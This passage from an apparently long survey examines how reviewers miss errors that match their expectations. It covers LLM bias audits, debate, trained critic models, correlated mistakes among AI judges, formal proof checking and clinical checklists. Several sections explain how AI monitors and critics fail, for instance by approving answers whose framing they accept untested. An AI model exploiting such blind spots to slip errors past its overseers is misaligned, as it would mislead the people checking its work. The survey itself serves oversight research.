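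Dividing the data makes each comparison less precise. If the auditors split 10,000 cases into four equal subgroups, the same gap in any one of them is only 2.4 standard errors. Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms, since about one in 20 will look significant by chance when nothing is wrong. Liberman and Newman-Toker warn similarly about meaningless patterns in large datasets, so they insist on controls.

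The auditors should also count the outputs both before and after people review them. Suppose 110 of 10,000 patients have a clot, and the AI system reports 110 clots, but 50 of those are false. It has then also missed 50 real clots, though its total is correct. If the reviewers expect heart failure, they might remove the 50 false clots and approve the 50 summaries that missed a real one. The approved summaries would then report only 60 clots, or 0.6%. Review would have halved the number of errors, but it would also have created the gap between the reported and true totals, and all the remaining errors would match the reviewers' prior.

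### Checking approved outputs at random

A gap in the totals shows that something is wrong but not which outputs are wrong. *Automating detection of diagnostic error of infectious diseases using machine learning* makes this criticism of SPADE, which measures errors on average but makes them hard to trace to individual patients. An NQF committee member similarly asked what a hospital could change if it didn't know which patients it had misdiagnosed. The auditors therefore also need to compare each output in a random sample of approved outputs with the truth.

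The sample has to be random because reviewers complain mainly about outputs that surprise them. Hospitals also use electronic triggers, which Khan and colleagues describe as algorithms that search records for red flags, such as a patient's unexpected return to the emergency department. Triggers can find many errors for each record that someone reads, but only errors that leave a sign the algorithm looks for. Reviewers can use a random sample to estimate how common errors are.

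If 0.5% of approved summaries miss a clot, a sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing none of them. The auditors would need about 600 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. They can take more of the sample from the subgroup where the totals looked wrong, if they allow for this when estimating the overall rate.

Having another doctor read the summary would not be enough, because that doctor may expect the same answer. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* describes a more thorough review. Two doctors separately read each patient's record in chronological order and scored it on a 13-item form for diagnostic errors, then took disagreements and uncertain cases to senior colleagues. They also read relevant records from after the patient left hospital. These later records are especially useful for finding errors that match doctors'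 expectations, because two careful doctors can share a mistaken belief that only a later scan would correct.

The auditors also need to check the actual condition of patients whose summaries looked ordinary. If only patients with a suspected clot get a scan, the auditors will miss the clots that nobody suspected and overestimate how well the reviewers perform. Following every patient in the sample for 30 days would reveal many of these clots without scanning everyone.

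### Demographic audits of language models

Researchers have already compared language models' outputs with rates from outside sources, mostly to look for racial and gender bias. In an early example, Zack, Lehman and colleagues asked GPT-4 to invent patients with each of 18 diagnoses (*Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, 2024). They collected 1,000 patients per diagnosis, enough to detect a seven-percentage-point gap, and compared the patients' race and gender with US figures.

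GPT-4 exaggerated real differences between groups. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common in women and in people of African ancestry, but 97% of the sarcoidosis patients GPT-4 made up were Black and 81% were Black women. A doctor reading any single case would find nothing wrong with it. When Zack and colleagues told the model to consider how common the disease was in each group, the results hardly changed. When they told it to avoid bias, it produced too many women and Black patients regardless of the disease.

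In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the audit with two models from early 2025 that reason before they answer, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. They found that at least one racial group's share was more than 20 percentage points from the published figure in 78% of diagnoses for o3-mini and 89% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 67% for GPT-4. In a sample of 20 cases, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning mentioned that diseases were "more prevalent in" certain groups but never gave rates.

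*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* found similar problems in Chinese models, one of which made 79.2% of its patients with high blood pressure male, compared with 42.4% in national data.

These results may be weaker evidence about medical judgment than they seem. As Docking and colleagues note, a model asked for one patient may describe a typical one. If a disease is somewhat more common in women, a model that always describes the typical patient will describe a woman every time, even if it would diagnose the disease equally well in a man. Although this exaggeration is different from a wrong diagnosis, it could still give future reviewers a mistaken prior if they learn from such cases as medical students.

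*Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* (Krieger, Hameed and colleagues, 2025) reports that 90% of the heart failure patients GPT-4 invented were men, although men make up about half of real cases. The researchers then took the notes of 50 real heart patients, made a male and a female version of each, and asked the newer GPT-4o for a ranked list of ten diagnoses 100 times per version. They compared these lists with each patient's discharge diagnosis.

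Changing the patient's gender significantly changed GPT-4o's accuracy in 11 of the 50 cases. GPT-4o did worse for the female version in eight and better in three, two of which were lung clots. If neither gender were at a disadvantage, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 23% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a general bias against women. Most of the differences were also small. In four of the 11 cases, GPT-4o ranked anxiety or panic higher for the woman, which matches a well-known error doctors make about women with heart problems.

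### Changing only the patient's label

Other audits change a patient's description and check whether the model's advice changes too. They don't need an outside rate, because two patients who differ only in an irrelevant label should get the same answer. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes one such experiment, in which Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. All the models sometimes recommended different treatment for the same condition because of the patient's background.

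Tessler, Omar and colleagues applied this design to dizziness, one of the symptoms that can hide a stroke, in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (2026). They gave 12 models 100 invented cases, each with no label and with 33 labels. The largest differences were in referrals to mental health services. For example, the models recommended a referral 7.7 percentage points less often when the patient was labelled homeless. They recommended brain scans 4 points more often for patients labelled low-income.

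The differences in referrals were largest when the cause of the dizziness was unclear, and they shrank when the case contained more useful information. This is the pattern we would expect from a prior, which has the most influence when there is little evidence. The pattern also suggests that auditors should look first at ambiguous cases, where reviewers are likely to rely on their own priors too.

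Zack and colleagues provide some evidence on a separate question, whether the models' biases match their reviewers'. They gave GPT-4 a vignette from an earlier experiment with cardiologists. The cardiologists had been more likely to consider angiography (an X-ray of the heart's arteries) very useful for men than for women, but had rated exercise stress tests about equally useful for both. GPT-4 had a clearer gender gap on the stress test, which it rated highly important for 71% of men and 58% of women. It gave angiography middling scores for both, slightly higher for men.

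GPT-4 also considered White men more likely than Black patients to be exaggerating their pain, the reverse of a familiar prejudice. A cardiologist who shared the usual biases would therefore have caught some of GPT-4's errors and missed others. Developers can't assume that a model trained on human writing has exactly the same biases as the people who check it.

None of these audits used outputs that a person had reviewed and approved. They show that researchers can detect biases in totals across many answers, even when no single answer reveals them, but they don't measure how many of the resulting errors reviewers would miss.

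### When the outside rate is wrong or missing

An outside rate used to audit an AI system can contain the same error as the system. If doctors rarely test for clots, hospital records will show few clots, and a model that misses the same ones will match the recorded rate and pass the audit. Even the 30-day figure in Ly and colleagues' research depends on someone eventually ordering a test. National figures on heart disease leave out women whose doctors mistook it for anxiety, so a model could match the official share of patients who are women exactly and still repeat the doctors' mistake.

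The best outside rates come from programmes or trials that test everyone, whether or not a doctor suspects the disease. For similar reasons, Liberman and Newman-Toker suggest checking SPADE against data from randomised trials or recordings of consultations, because ordinary records are often incomplete and their reviewers are prone to hindsight bias. They acknowledge that nobody has directly validated the method against an independent standard. They think the most convincing test would be to improve the diagnosis of dizziness and see whether fewer strokes follow.

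Many AI tasks have no outside rate to compare against. Nobody knows what share of contracts an AI legal assistant should find enforceable, or how often an AI summary of a war should cite economic causes. Auditors can add cases with known answers to the reviewers' work, or change an irrelevant detail and see whether the conclusion changes. Neither method shows whether the system's ordinary conclusions are right overall. Changing an irrelevant detail will not reveal an error that affects every version of a case equally.

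A base-rate audit also requires someone to suspect the mistaken conclusion, which is difficult when everyone believes it. Looking back from bad outcomes requires less foresight. A software company could check which kinds of AI-written code its reviewers had approved unusually often before its worst failures, much as Newman-Toker and colleagues ranked the diagnoses that came before a stroke. This would find a mistaken belief that nobody had questioned, but only after it had caused harm that somebody noticed and could trace.

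## Tests of adversarial and independent reviewers

Audits find errors only after someone has approved the work containing them. A second reviewer could stop these errors earlier, but only by noticing ones that the first reviewer misses.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 65% of prior-matching errors. If they miss errors independently, about 42% (0.65 × 0.65) will get past both. Out of 100 errors, the first reviewer catches 35 and the second catches another 23. But if the second reviewer misses 90% of what the first one missed, 58.5% will get past both, and the second catches only six or seven more. The second reviewer's own miss rate could be 65% in both cases, so a developer can't tell from accuracy alone whether the two reviewers miss errors independently.

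A second reviewer helps in this calculation because a single objection is enough to stop an output. Under majority voting, adding similar raters made a shared error more likely to pass. However, a second reviewer also increases false alarms. If each reviewer independently objects to 10% of correct outputs, at least one will object to 19% of them.

### Hiding the first opinion

A reviewer who has seen a colleague's conclusion may adopt it. In a blinded second reading, two radiologists read the same scan without seeing each other's reports, so a disagreement alerts them to a possible mistake. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues, 2026) describes two cancers found this way at an institution where two radiologists independently read every screening mammogram. The first reader reported nothing in either case. In one woman, the second reader noticed a faint distortion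 visible in only one of the two standard views, and in the other, an abnormality near the edge of the image. Biopsies found invasive cancer in both women.

Chotai and colleagues use another case to illustrate over-reliance on earlier reports. In 2015, a radiologist judged some calcium deposits to be harmless. Five years later, a different radiologist noticed that they had slowly multiplied and looked suspicious, and the patient turned out to have early breast cancer. Chotai and colleagues advise radiologists to form their own view before opening earlier reports. These are teaching examples, so they show how a second reader can help but not how often.

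In the Swedish screening trial, about a quarter of cancers were either missed by two radiologists working without AI or not yet visible. The trial doesn't show how many a single radiologist would have found. A second reading also takes another radiologist's time on every scan, and nearly all scans are normal.

A single reviewer can apply the same idea by judging a case before seeing the AI's answer. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend this, but in the experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong AI results about a third of the time whether or not they judged first. Judging first is even less promising when the AI's error matches the reviewer's prior, because the reviewer's first answer is then the same mistake. Clinicians in the melanoma experiment also judged first, and they kept most of the mistakes that the AI repeated.

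Judging first also takes up the reading time that some systems are meant to save. A doctor who has to read the whole record before opening the summary, for example, gains little from the summary.

An easier option is to hide only the conclusion. The heart failure study by Ly and colleagues suggests passing on a patient's symptoms instead of a suspected diagnosis, so that the triage nurse writes "short of breath" and leaves out "heart failure". If the nurse's mention of heart failure caused the whole gap in testing, leaving it out would mean roughly 30 extra tests for each additional clot found on the day. This estimate is optimistic because the doctor would still see heart failure in the patient's history.

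Hiding information from an AI reviewer has had small effects so far. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) used 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. The model reviewed its own work either in the original conversation or in a new session containing only the finished text. It scored 27.1% in the original conversation and 28.6% in the new session on a measure that rewards finding real errors and avoiding false alarms. The difference was not statistically significant.

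### Debate

Reviewers can also be assigned to oppose each other. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Proponents hope that exposing a falsehood is easier than defending one. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on judges chosen for their existing beliefs. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, recruited from 650 people screened online.

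The judges assessed claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. For each claim, a judge first answered true or false and gave a confidence rating. Then either two copies of GPT-4o debated the claim over three rounds, or a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one side, which was correct half the time. The debaters and advisers had reference sources to cite, and the judge could question the debaters or adviser before giving a final answer. Each task took about 11 minutes, and the analysis covered 448 debate sessions and 448 single-adviser sessions.

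| Judges | Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Single adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Single adviser | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points in both groups. The paper's headline figure for mainstream judges, a 15.2% improvement, compares debate with the single adviser. About half of that gap arose because the single adviser made these judges less accurate. Among sceptics, debate's lead over the single adviser was 4.7 points and was not statistically significant. The difference between the two groups was also not significant in an analysis that allowed for repeated answers from the same person.

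The single-adviser sessions also allow a direct comparison between errors that match the judge's prior and errors that contradict it. When the adviser argued for a wrong answer, the judge ended up wrong in 81% of sessions (73 of 90) if the judge had already given that answer, and in 51% (71 of 140) if the judge had started with the right one. The gap appeared among both mainstream judges (91% against 61%) and sceptics (72% against 39%). It resembles the gap in the melanoma data and has the same weakness, because people who ignored the adviser would also produce it.

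The published rates imply that debate corrected about 43% of mainstream judges' wrong first answers, barely more than the single adviser's 42%. Debate came out ahead because it talked judges out of correct answers in only 8.6% of sessions, against 22.9% for the single adviser. The 42% is an average, since the single adviser corrected 78% of these judges' mistakes when it argued against them and 9% when it argued for them. Debate always includes both an opponent and a defender of the judge's mistake, so it guards against false confirmation but also gives the mistake an advocate every time.

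Judges can become less accurate when an adviser argues against their answer and no one defends it. When the single adviser happened to argue against a judge's first answer, whether or not that answer was right, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. It fell from 65.5% to 52.6% among mainstream judges but rose from 59.8% to 65.4% among sceptics. An organisation that appoints a devil's advocate to attack every conclusion should expect to abandon some correct ones.

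Firm beliefs were the hardest to change. After debate, judges corrected 61.5% of their wrong first answers when their confidence was below 40%, but only 33.3% when it was above 70%. With the single adviser, they corrected 41.9% of those confident mistakes, though the difference from debate could be due to chance.

Rahman and colleagues chose claims that a layperson could plausibly get wrong, such as whether homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. A person's general view of the pandemic may not determine their answer to a question like that, so each judge's first answer is a better record of their prior than the group they belonged to. Because every judge gave a first answer, the experiment can't show whether doing so helped.

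The format also contributed to the result, because the alternative to a true-or-false claim is already given. In the breathless woman's case, a debater assigned to argue against heart failure would first have to think of a lung clot and find the nurse's note. If it argued for asthma instead, the doctor would probably reject the objection and become more confident in the diagnosis of heart failure.

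### Models trained to criticise

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that points out problems in answers. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded what was wrong. They then ranked critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used the rankings for RLHF. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could more easily tell a useful critique from one that only sounded good.

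CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to the reviewers writing shorter reviews and partly to their not knowing the software libraries involved, and neither reason has much to do with priors.

Another of their tests is closer to errors that match overseers' priors. They ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, they asked people to recheck the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. Second raters who saw no critique gave "flawless" answers similarly poor ratings only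 6% of the time.

This is good evidence that a critic can find errors that a second rater from the same pool would miss. But the comparison overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT picked out, and some critiques may have persuaded people of faults that weren't there. No one recorded whether the original raters missed these errors because they believed them.

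CriticGPT also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than human reviewers did. People who edited its critiques reported fewer than the model alone, but more than people working without it. Longer lists of complaints were more likely to include both the real bug and false ones, and McAleese and colleagues did not know what balance between the two would be best for training. They also warn that critic models could replace some human biases with consistent biases of their own.

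OpenAI's later code reviewer, trained as part of GPT-5-Codex, can search a whole codebase and run programs. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) say they deliberately accepted more missed errors in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a noisy tool. In their view, a comment is worth making if the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance that it is correct, outweighs the effort of checking it plus the expected harm from a false alarm. The reviewer commented on 36% of code changes written entirely by OpenAI's cloud coding agent. A revision followed 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people.

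Those percentages measure whether the author was convinced, which can differ from whether the comment was right. An author who holds a mistaken belief will see a correct objection to it as a false alarm. If developers tuned a critic by how often people act on its comments, they could end up removing its objections to errors that match those people's priors. Trębacz and colleagues prefer a more sensitive checker during training, when no person has to read every complaint.

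False alarms become a larger problem as systems improve. Suppose one output in 1,000 contains a serious error, and a critic catches 90% of these errors but objects to 1% of correct outputs. In 10,000 outputs, it will raise about 9 real alarms and 100 false ones. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports that at MagicSchool, an education company that uses 21 AI evaluators, a false alarm rate as low as 1% overwhelmed the analysts once real failures had become rare. A person who has just dismissed 20 false alarms will probably not give the next one much time, especially if the output looks right.

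A critic can also make results worse. *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) studied critics that guide an automated search for good machine-learning models. Because the search keeps the best result found so far, it can tolerate random mistakes by the critic, but not mistakes that consistently push it in one direction. The harm seemed to depend on how badly the critic's priors fitted the task. The paper recommends comparing results with and without a critic before relying on one, a comparison that few of the experiments on human reviewers included.

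### Errors that AI reviewers share

The main objection to AI reviewers is that they may share the mistakes of the model they review, as well as people's misconceptions, because models learn from much of the same human writing. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the field, warns that a judge from the same model family could pass clinical errors that the whole family fails to recognise.

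Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are right, so the measure removes the agreement that their accuracy would produce anyway:

*similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right. If their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, both would be right on 49% of questions and would pick the same wrong option on 3%, for a chance agreement of 52%. If they actually agree on 64%, their similarity is 0.12 / 0.48, or 0.25. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.)

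Nine models then judged written answers from a range of other models, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate judges resemble accurate models. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges and remained statistically significant for all nine. In one example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate.

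A comparison of 130 models from different developers found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. This is worrying because people will probably rely more on AI reviewers as models' errors become harder for people to spot. However, the tests used multiple-choice questions, and the results are only correlations, because nobody tested whether making a model less similar to its judge changed its score.

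Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend in a larger set of models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Picking at random among the wrong options would give 33%. On another set, where most questions had ten options, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company agreed more on their mistakes, and so did accurate models, even those from different companies.

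Random picking sets a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong options are much more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. A mistake in the answer key would also make good models appear to err together. For a second reviewer, though, why errors are shared matters less than the fact that they are. Kim and colleagues showed that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer correct when it would have made the same mistake. It also underrates more accurate models, because it rejects correct answers to questions it gets wrong. Rejecting correct answers did the most damage in the earlier worked example, where raters penalised a surprising truth.

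Consulting more models does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary AI judges with Jev, a model that outputs only probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts. Although the two kinds of judge work very differently, 96.0% of the other judges' verdicts repeated Jev's answer on the errors it was most confident about, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to another judge improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. Some of Jev's "errors" are disagreements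 with human ratings of qualities such as how good an essay is, where all the models may have followed a stricter convention than the raters.

Song found a more encouraging result with planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the text found 42.7% of them, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. The original model's two reviews also overlapped more in the errors they found than reviews by different models did. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer instead of a different one. Because the errors were planted, the original model also had no particular reason to accept them as correct, and it might find fewer of its own mistakes.

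Even a critic that shares no false belief with the model may not check the answer properly. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), AI critics approved wrong answers more often than they invented objections to right ones. In 85 to 100% of the reviews that wrongly approved an answer, the critic had accepted the other model's framing of the problem without testing it.

The evidence above concerns errors that models share with each other. There is much less evidence on how often an AI reviewer shares the false beliefs of the people it is supposed to back up. The overlap is not complete, since CriticGPT found problems that raters had passed and GPT-4's gender biases only partly matched those of cardiologists. It may be large for common misconceptions, since the reward model used for Claude 2 often scored the false answer higher. Developers could measure the overlap by collecting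 errors that human reviewers had approved and that later came to light, then counting how many a proposed AI reviewer catches. That would estimate the 90% in the opening calculation, which a general accuracy score cannot do.

### A check without expectations

Lean, the best-known proof checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows from its axioms by fixed rules, regardless of how likely the theorem seemed to be true. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, with the exponent formalised in Lean. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the exponent describes how quickly the work of multiplying two large square tables of numbers grows with their size. Many researchers had expected an exponent of 2, which would mean that doubling the width of the tables multiplies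 the work by about 4. With an exponent of 9/4, doubling the width multiplies the work by about 4.8.

Experts would have read this 111-page argument closely anyway, because it contradicted what many of them believed. They might have checked a flawed proof that the exponent is 2 less carefully, because its conclusion would have matched those beliefs. Lean would have rejected such a proof at the first invalid step. OpenAI's unformalised work had no such check, and in October the company withdrew three manuscripts in algebraic geometry after someone found a sign error.

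People's expectations can still affect how they read the formal statement. Lean confirms that the proof establishes that statement, but a person has to confirm that it means what everyone thinks it means. Maier found the statement short and clear, and checking a short definition is far easier than checking 111 pages. The statement covers methods that use addition, subtraction and multiplication, whereas the paper's theorem also allows division, but this difference matters little for the exponent.

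The checking program could contain a bug, but a second reviewer is easy to add here. In *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, Go Check Yourself (2026) rebuilt Lean code behind a lower bound used in the proof and ran it through two checkers written in different programming languages, and both accepted it.

Very few tasks allow this kind of review. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that automatic checking works well in mathematics and code but is unavailable for many tasks that matter in practice, including open-ended questions and complex work by AI agents. Even in programming, most checks are tests, which cover only the cases somebody thought to include. In medicine, nobody can state "this woman is breathless because of her heart" as a theorem. The closest available check is a scan of her lungs,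 which a doctor who is sure of the answer has no reason to order.

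## Trials of diagnostic checklists and scoring rubrics

A checklist might give that doctor a reason to order the scan. AHRQ distinguishes two types. A *general* checklist ("process-focused" in AHRQ's terms) prompts doctors to reconsider their reasoning, whatever the symptom. A *specific* checklist ("content-specific") gives them information about the particular problem, such as the possible causes of a symptom.

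In *Checklists to Reduce Diagnostic Errors*, Ely, Graber and Croskerry (2011) proposed a general checklist for all diagnoses and specific ones for particular complaints. They borrowed the idea from aviation, where pilots adopted checklists after a 1935 crash in which the pilot forgot to release a lock on the controls. The general checklist includes taking the patient's full history oneself, asking "Why can't this be something else?" and considering the worst case. The specific checklists cover 46 symptoms and other complaints, and mark the causes that are dangerous and those that doctors often miss.

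In the invented case, a doctor who believes that the woman has heart failure could answer the general question in seconds. The woman has had the disease for years, her ankles are swollen, and the doctor can think of no other cause. A specific list for breathlessness would include a lung clot, so the doctor would not have to think of it unaided. One general item might work just as well, though. A doctor who took a full history instead of relying on the AI summary would probably hear about the knee operation, but would lose the time that the summary saves.

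In *Rethinking clinical decision-making to improve clinical reasoning*, Corrao and Argano (2022) describe a different check, in which the doctor asks what findings to expect if the suspected diagnosis is right. If heart failure explains the breathlessness, a blood test should show a raised level of BNP, a hormone that a strained heart releases, and the large vein leading to the heart should be wide. This check would not help much here, because long-standing heart failure can keep both signs abnormal and a large lung clot can also cause them. The doctor needs findings that distinguish the two diseases, such as pain in only one calf.

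Ely and colleagues report a real case much like hers. A 90-year-old woman with chronic lung disease came to a clinic short of breath, four days after doctors there had treated her for a flare-up. Her wheezing cleared with treatment, but she still felt breathless. Her doctors went through the breathlessness list, which prompted them to order a blood test for clots. The result was about 28 times the normal limit, and a scan found clots in her lungs. Ely and colleagues warn that many other reviews of the list changed nothing, and that many led to further tests that came back negative.

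A checklist could cause many false alarms. If it led doctors to test another 100 breathless heart failure patients, chosen no better than at random, they would find about one clot, based on the 30-day rate in the VA records.

### Lists of possible diagnoses

Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, tested a general prompt and a checklist specific to breathlessness. Ninety medical students in Berlin each diagnosed six simulated patients with breathlessness, choosing from 30 tests. One group only gave a diagnosis. A second group was given the general prompt, which told them to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered before choosing one. The third group did the same with a list of 17 causes of breathlessness, which included the correct diagnosis for half of the patients.

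| Aid | Correct diagnoses | Time per patient | Confidence, from 10 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 2 min 59 s | 59 |
| General prompt | 53% | 3 min 28 s | 65 |
| List that included the correct diagnosis | 75% | 3 min 52 s | 73 |
| List that omitted it | 43% | 4 min 20 s | 68 |

Only the list that included the correct diagnosis made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. The general prompt may have failed partly because students did not always choose the correct diagnosis after thinking of it. Students who received this prompt wrote down the correct diagnosis 69% of the time but settled on it only 53% of the time.

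The drop from 49% to 43% could easily be chance, but the rise in confidence was significant. An incomplete list made students more confident but not more accurate, even though the researchers had warned them that the correct diagnosis might be missing. On these figures, a list would still be better than no aid if it included the correct diagnosis more than about a fifth of the time. But only patients whose disease is on the list benefit, so it doesn't help those whose disease was left out because the people who wrote the list thought it unlikely.

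The lists did not lead students to order more tests. This is weak evidence about false alarms, because tests in a simulation are free and students without any aid already ordered 24 of the 30. The patients also had typical symptoms, so the experiment didn't test whether a list can overcome a misleading first impression.

Results with real patients are less encouraging. Ely and Graber (2015), in *Checklists to prevent diagnostic errors*, randomly assigned 14 primary care doctors to work as usual or to read a list of diagnoses aloud after examining each patient. The list did not significantly reduce errors, but the trial had only 100 patients. With 50 in each group, it would have detected a drop in errors from 15% of patients to 7.5% only about a fifth of the time. *Diagnostic Errors*, an experiment with trainees in oral and maxillofacial surgery, also found no significant benefit from such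 lists.

### Checklists for reading heart tracings

*Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions* (Sibbald, de Bruin and van Merrienboer, 2013) has the best result for a specific checklist. Fifteen cardiology fellows with 8 to 11 years' experience of reading heart tracings interpreted difficult tracings and then checked their work. They corrected a net 19.2% of their errors when they had a list of features to examine, such as rate and rhythm, compared with 1.8% when they didn't.

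Checking took 63 seconds per tracing with the list and 35 seconds without, so each additional corrected error required just under two minutes of extra checking. Four readings got worse with the list and seven got worse without it, so the list did little visible harm. However, the fellows always checked without the list first and then used it on different tracings, so practice or more obvious mistakes in the second set could explain part of the gain.

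AHRQ's *Content-Specific Checklists* reports smaller gains on other tasks. Medical students detected 50.1% of abnormalities on chest X-rays with a checklist, compared with 41.9% without one. A checklist for examining the heart raised residents' accuracy from 46% to 51%, but only if they could gather more information while using it. The same condition would apply to AI summaries, because a reviewer who has only the summary can't use the item "recent surgery" to discover an operation that the summary left out.

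None of the trials had doctors check an AI's work. The closest to a test of prior-matching errors is *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation* (Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues, 2019). Sixty-one doctors read 20 heart tracings, ten of which the researchers had chosen to mislead them. In some of these ten, the patient's description suggested a plausible but wrong diagnosis. One group checked their answers against a list of cognitive biases, another used a list of ECG features, and a third was told only to check carefully.

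The misleading descriptions seem to have worked, since doctors made 1.08 errors per tracing when the description suggested a wrong diagnosis, compared with 0.67 on tracings that weren't designed to mislead. But neither checklist significantly reduced errors, and the list of biases didn't help even on the misleading tracings. Across all three groups, doctors changed only 97 of 1,220 answers, and those changes left the number of errors the same. The groups were small, and the tracings were easier than those in the 2013 experiment, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. Even so, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to stop confirmation bias by reminding reviewers about it.

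### Which kind works better

Specific checklists have done better in trials than general ones, though not clearly better. AHRQ reports that medical students in an experiment by Shimizu and colleagues did significantly better with a list of diagnoses than by intuition, while a general debiasing checklist had no significant effect. Sibbald and colleagues describe the differences in that experiment as very small and inconsistent.

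The meta-analysis *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) covers 29 experiments with 2,732 participants. Excluding the three experiments that included training, the tools improved diagnostic accuracy by an average of 0.20 standard deviations, which means the average participant with a tool did better than about 58% of those without one. The analysis found no factor that reliably made the benefit larger, so it doesn't show which kind of tool is better.

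Doctors also have to use the tool. In *Implementation of diagnostic pauses in the ambulatory setting*, clinicians received 135 alerts prompting them to pause over a diagnosis. They responded to 61% of the alerts and reported doing something new after 13%. An audit six months later found that the diagnosis had changed in 13% of cases, though these were not necessarily the same patients.

Prior-matching errors occur when a doctor feels sure of a diagnosis and so has little reason to open a checklist. Ely and colleagues point out that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, but they expect doctors to be sceptical if told to use a checklist they think they don't need. They suggest looking for fixed triggers for using one, such as a patient returning to the emergency department with the same problem. For AI outputs, the trigger could be any conclusion that a base-rate audit has shown to be too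 common.

### Teaching the distinguishing features

Training can supply the same knowledge in advance, as it did in the Brazilian experiment by Mamede and colleagues. All 91 residents practised telling similar diseases apart, with feedback, but some studied causes of chronic diarrhoea and others causes of jaundice. On cases where a planted diagnosis could mislead them, residents who had studied the relevant diseases scored 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the others.

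In cases without a planted diagnosis, the training made no significant difference (0.36 against 0.41), so it seems to have protected residents from the misleading cue without making them better at diagnosis in general. This is better evidence of protection against a planted expectation than any of the checklist trials provide. But the trained residents still got 60% of the cases with a planted diagnosis wrong. The protection was also narrow, because the residents who scored 0.24 had received the same kind of training on the other group of diseases.

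People who review AI answers could train in this way on pairs of answers that a system tends to confuse, provided someone has already identified those pairs. For a breathless patient, they might learn that heart failure usually makes both legs swell, whereas a clot that started in a leg vein often makes only one leg sore.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

A developer can apply a rubric to every output, including those that nobody doubts, and can also train a model on the scores. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes one method. Small language models write several answers to a user's instruction. A larger model then uses these answers to write yes-or-no questions about the ways they could fail, each with a weight from 0 to 100 for its importance. The researchers produced checklists for 130,000 instructions this way.

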